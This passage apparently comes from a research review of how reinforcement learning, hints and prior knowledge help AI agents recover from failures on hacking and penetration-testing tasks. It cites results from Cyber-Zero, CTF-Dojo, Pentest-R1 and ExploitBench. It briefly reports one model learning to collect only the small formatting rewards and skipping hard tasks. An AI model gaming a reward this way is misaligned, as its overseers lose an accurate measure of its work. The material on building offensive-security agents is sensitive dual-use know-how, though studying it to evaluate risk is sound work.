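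Doubling the number of training passes through the 33 attempts helped the model solve more of the practice tasks on its first try, but its attempts became more alike, and it solved fewer tasks when it had many tries. If its actions within an attempt also become less varied, an agent trained too narrowly on its successes might have fewer alternatives to try after a failure, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

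They also found a way to use failed attempts without any training. After each failure, the model read the transcript and revised its own instructions for the next try. This solved more tasks than simply starting again with the same number of tries. Unlike in the log experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues, a second try alone can't explain the gain, though the tasks here were fairly easy. Even so, when Wei and colleagues allowed more rounds within an attempt, the agent often repeated one command without making progress.

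*Mastermind* (2026) uses another design that could help separate the causes. One model learns to propose strategies for reproducing real software flaws, and a second model carries them out. The second model receives no training, so its technical skill stays the same and any improvement has to come from better strategies. The strategies also draw on records of earlier attempts, so the first model can learn which approaches failed.

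### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Within security, some evidence suggests that the benefits of training carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Zhuo and colleagues excluded the competitions in their test sets from the Cyber-Zero training data, and on all three sets success rose and looping fell. The gains were less impressive on the harder sets. Qwen3-32B went from solving two of the 40 Cybench tasks to solving seven, and from 4.7% to 13.5% of a university-level set.

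*Pentest-R1* used one set of tasks for live training and two others for testing. Muzsai and colleagues trained only on codebreaking and report gains on multiple-choice cryptography questions and on picoCTF, a competition that also includes web and forensic tasks. Their main result is a weaker test of transfer, because the generated test tasks use the same 50 types of cipher and protocol as the training tasks, with only details such as the keys changed.

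Training on other kinds of agent work transferred badly to security. In the Cyber-Zero tests, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained to fix software projects, solved 12.7% of the hacking tasks, compared with 23.2% for a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills don't carry over, but they also found that the smaller model failed to follow basic instructions. Narrow training had apparently damaged it, so its score is weak evidence of whether it had learned to recover from errors. After Cyber-Zero training, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 26.3% of the tasks, almost as many as the general model with the same training (27.9%).

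*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. After imitation, it scored between 68% and 85% on three tests of security knowledge, but only 24.4% and 9.6% on two sets of general questions that require combining several facts. Reinforcement learning then improved these general scores substantially, although its training data didn't target them. The report attributes the gain to better instruction-following. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can change a model's general habits, but these tests don't measure recovery from failed steps, because answering a question involves no failed commands to repair.

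None of these teams tested whether training on hacking tasks improved recovery in ordinary office or coding work. That would be a much better test of whether the training changes how models respond to failure in general.

### What hints show about missing knowledge

Hints can give models knowledge without any training. In the CTF-Dojo project, Zhuo and colleagues ran six models on 658 tasks, with and without hints. The hints were published solutions with the flags removed. On average, the models solved 168 tasks without the hints and 217 with them.

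| Model | Solved without hints | Solved with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% |

The average gain of 7.4 percentage points understates the effect, because published solutions were available for only 150 of the 658 tasks. If results on the other 508 stayed about the same, all 49 extra successes came from those 150, a gain of roughly 33 points on those tasks. The models evidently failed many tasks because they lacked something that a written solution could supply.

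However, a written solution contains the plan as well as facts, and a model that starts with the right plan avoids dead ends altogether. The experiment therefore can't show whether the hints prevented failures or helped the models recover from them. Giving the hint only after the first failed step would separate the two effects.

Some failures in this project came from faulty set-ups rather than a lack of knowledge. DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 156 tasks in four tries when the set-up stayed the same, but 217 when details such as port numbers and file locations changed between tries. One reason is that the automatically built set-ups sometimes contained mistakes, which a fresh version could remove. An agent may have no way to recover from such a mistake.

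Muzsai and colleagues found that hints can also make a model perform worse. GPT-4.1 solved 17 of their 50 codebreaking tasks with a Python tool and 22 when it also had a hint, but adding a hint lowered Llama-3.1-70B's total from nine to six. They report that hints sometimes led weaker models to write programs that tried every possibility until the system ran out of memory. Knowing which method to use doesn't help if the model can't carry it out well, as UK AISI had already found when it gave hints to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

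Hints made no difference for o3. With or without a hint, it solved 16 of the 50 tasks when it had no tools and 46 when it had the Python tool. Without the tool, it was apparently limited mainly by being unable to run code and see the result, though it also had only half as many tokens. A strong model may need a way to test its ideas more than it needs security facts.

### How knowledge helps after a failure

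Besides preventing failures, knowledge can supply the alternative that an agent needs after one. Suppose an agent knows two methods for a step, and each works with probability q. If the agent switches methods after a failure with probability s, its recovery rate is

r = s × q

With q = 0.5, an agent that always switches recovers half of the time, and one that switches half of the time recovers a quarter of the time. An agent that knows only one method never recovers in this example, because it has nothing to switch to. So training a model to switch more often helps only if it knows another method, and extra knowledge doesn't help a model that keeps repeating the same one.

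Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that their agents did best on common kinds of challenge and worst on those that required them to discover something unusual and adapt over a longer attempt. This may be partly because a model has probably seen several methods for a common task in its training data, but may have no other method to try after its first failure on an unusual one.

GPT-6 Astra recovered this way in OpenAI's ExploitBench test by switching to a browser flaw from its training data. Repeating the test with flaws published after the model's training would show how much such knowledge contributes to recovery.

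According to unconfirmed figures, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version built from recent vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, contains neither figure, so they are a poor basis for conclusions. Even if they are right, the 61-point gap may not be due only to memorization of older flaws. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, for example because developers have added protections to the software. Testers could check this with an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the recent set, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

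Astra can also find previously unknown flaws, so remembering known flaws can't account for everything it does. Its knowledge of similar flaws can still help it choose where to look and what to try next.

### What developers and evaluators say

Public explanations of the gains in leading models are mostly judgements. Irregular thinks reasoning, training data and harnesses all contributed to the late-2025 jump on its hard private tasks. That view is reasonable, and its staff have seen far more transcripts than outsiders have. But Irregular doesn't claim to know how much each factor contributed, and its data can't show this. Each point on its chart averages the best models available at the time, and Irregular says the harnesses also differed.

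OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra made large advances in both agentic coding and security, but doesn't say what caused them. A general cause such as agent training could explain both advances, but so could a training programme that included more material on both fields. The system card describes the training in general terms, not in enough detail to show which explanation is right.

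*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* makes the most confident claim about causes, which concerns open models. It concludes that the design of the reward drives the gains from reinforcement learning in this field more than the size of the model or the source of the examples. The evidence looks thin because the studies it covers use different models, tasks and harnesses, which makes the effect of the reward hard to isolate. The survey also cites a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from over 300 published solutions and security manuals and then outperformed a 70-billion-parameter general model on a test of reasoning about intrusions. That training involved no reward, so the result shows only that specialised material can make up for size.

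The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for leading models is AISI's test of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, but AISI doesn't say what training took place between them.

### From small open models to frontier models

The training experiments show ways to improve recovery, but they may be a poor guide to why it improved in the leading models. Much of the measured benefit came from correcting basic faults in the small models, which invented results, broke formatting rules and repeated commands before training. In the Cyber-Zero tests, training cut looping by a similar proportion at every model size, but the larger models looped less to begin with. A leading model that hardly ever loops would gain little from the same training.

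The source of the examples also differs. Cyber-Zero trained models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to imitate attempts written by DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 671 billion. Some of the gain is therefore a transfer of skill from a stronger model to weaker ones. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy from and has to rely more on human examples, the model's own successes or rewards for outcomes. The experiment by Wei and colleagues is closer to that situation, but it used only 33 attempts.

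The training attempts were also shorter than those on AISI's ranges. The *Pentest-R1* model had eight turns per attempt during training, and the model that Muzsai and colleagues trained could call its tool four times. AISI's ranges can require dozens of linked steps over many hours. Teaching a model to fix a broken script on the next turn may not help it abandon a plan it has followed for hours.

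Small experiments could also understate what reinforcement learning does for a stronger model. Muzsai and colleagues trained only on easy tasks because their model rarely solved hard ones and learned to collect only the small rewards for correct formatting and working code. A model that already solves a fair share of hard tasks would produce successes to learn from, including some in which it recovered late. This kind of training could therefore improve recovery in leading models much more than these experiments suggest, but their developers haven't published the comparisons that would show it.
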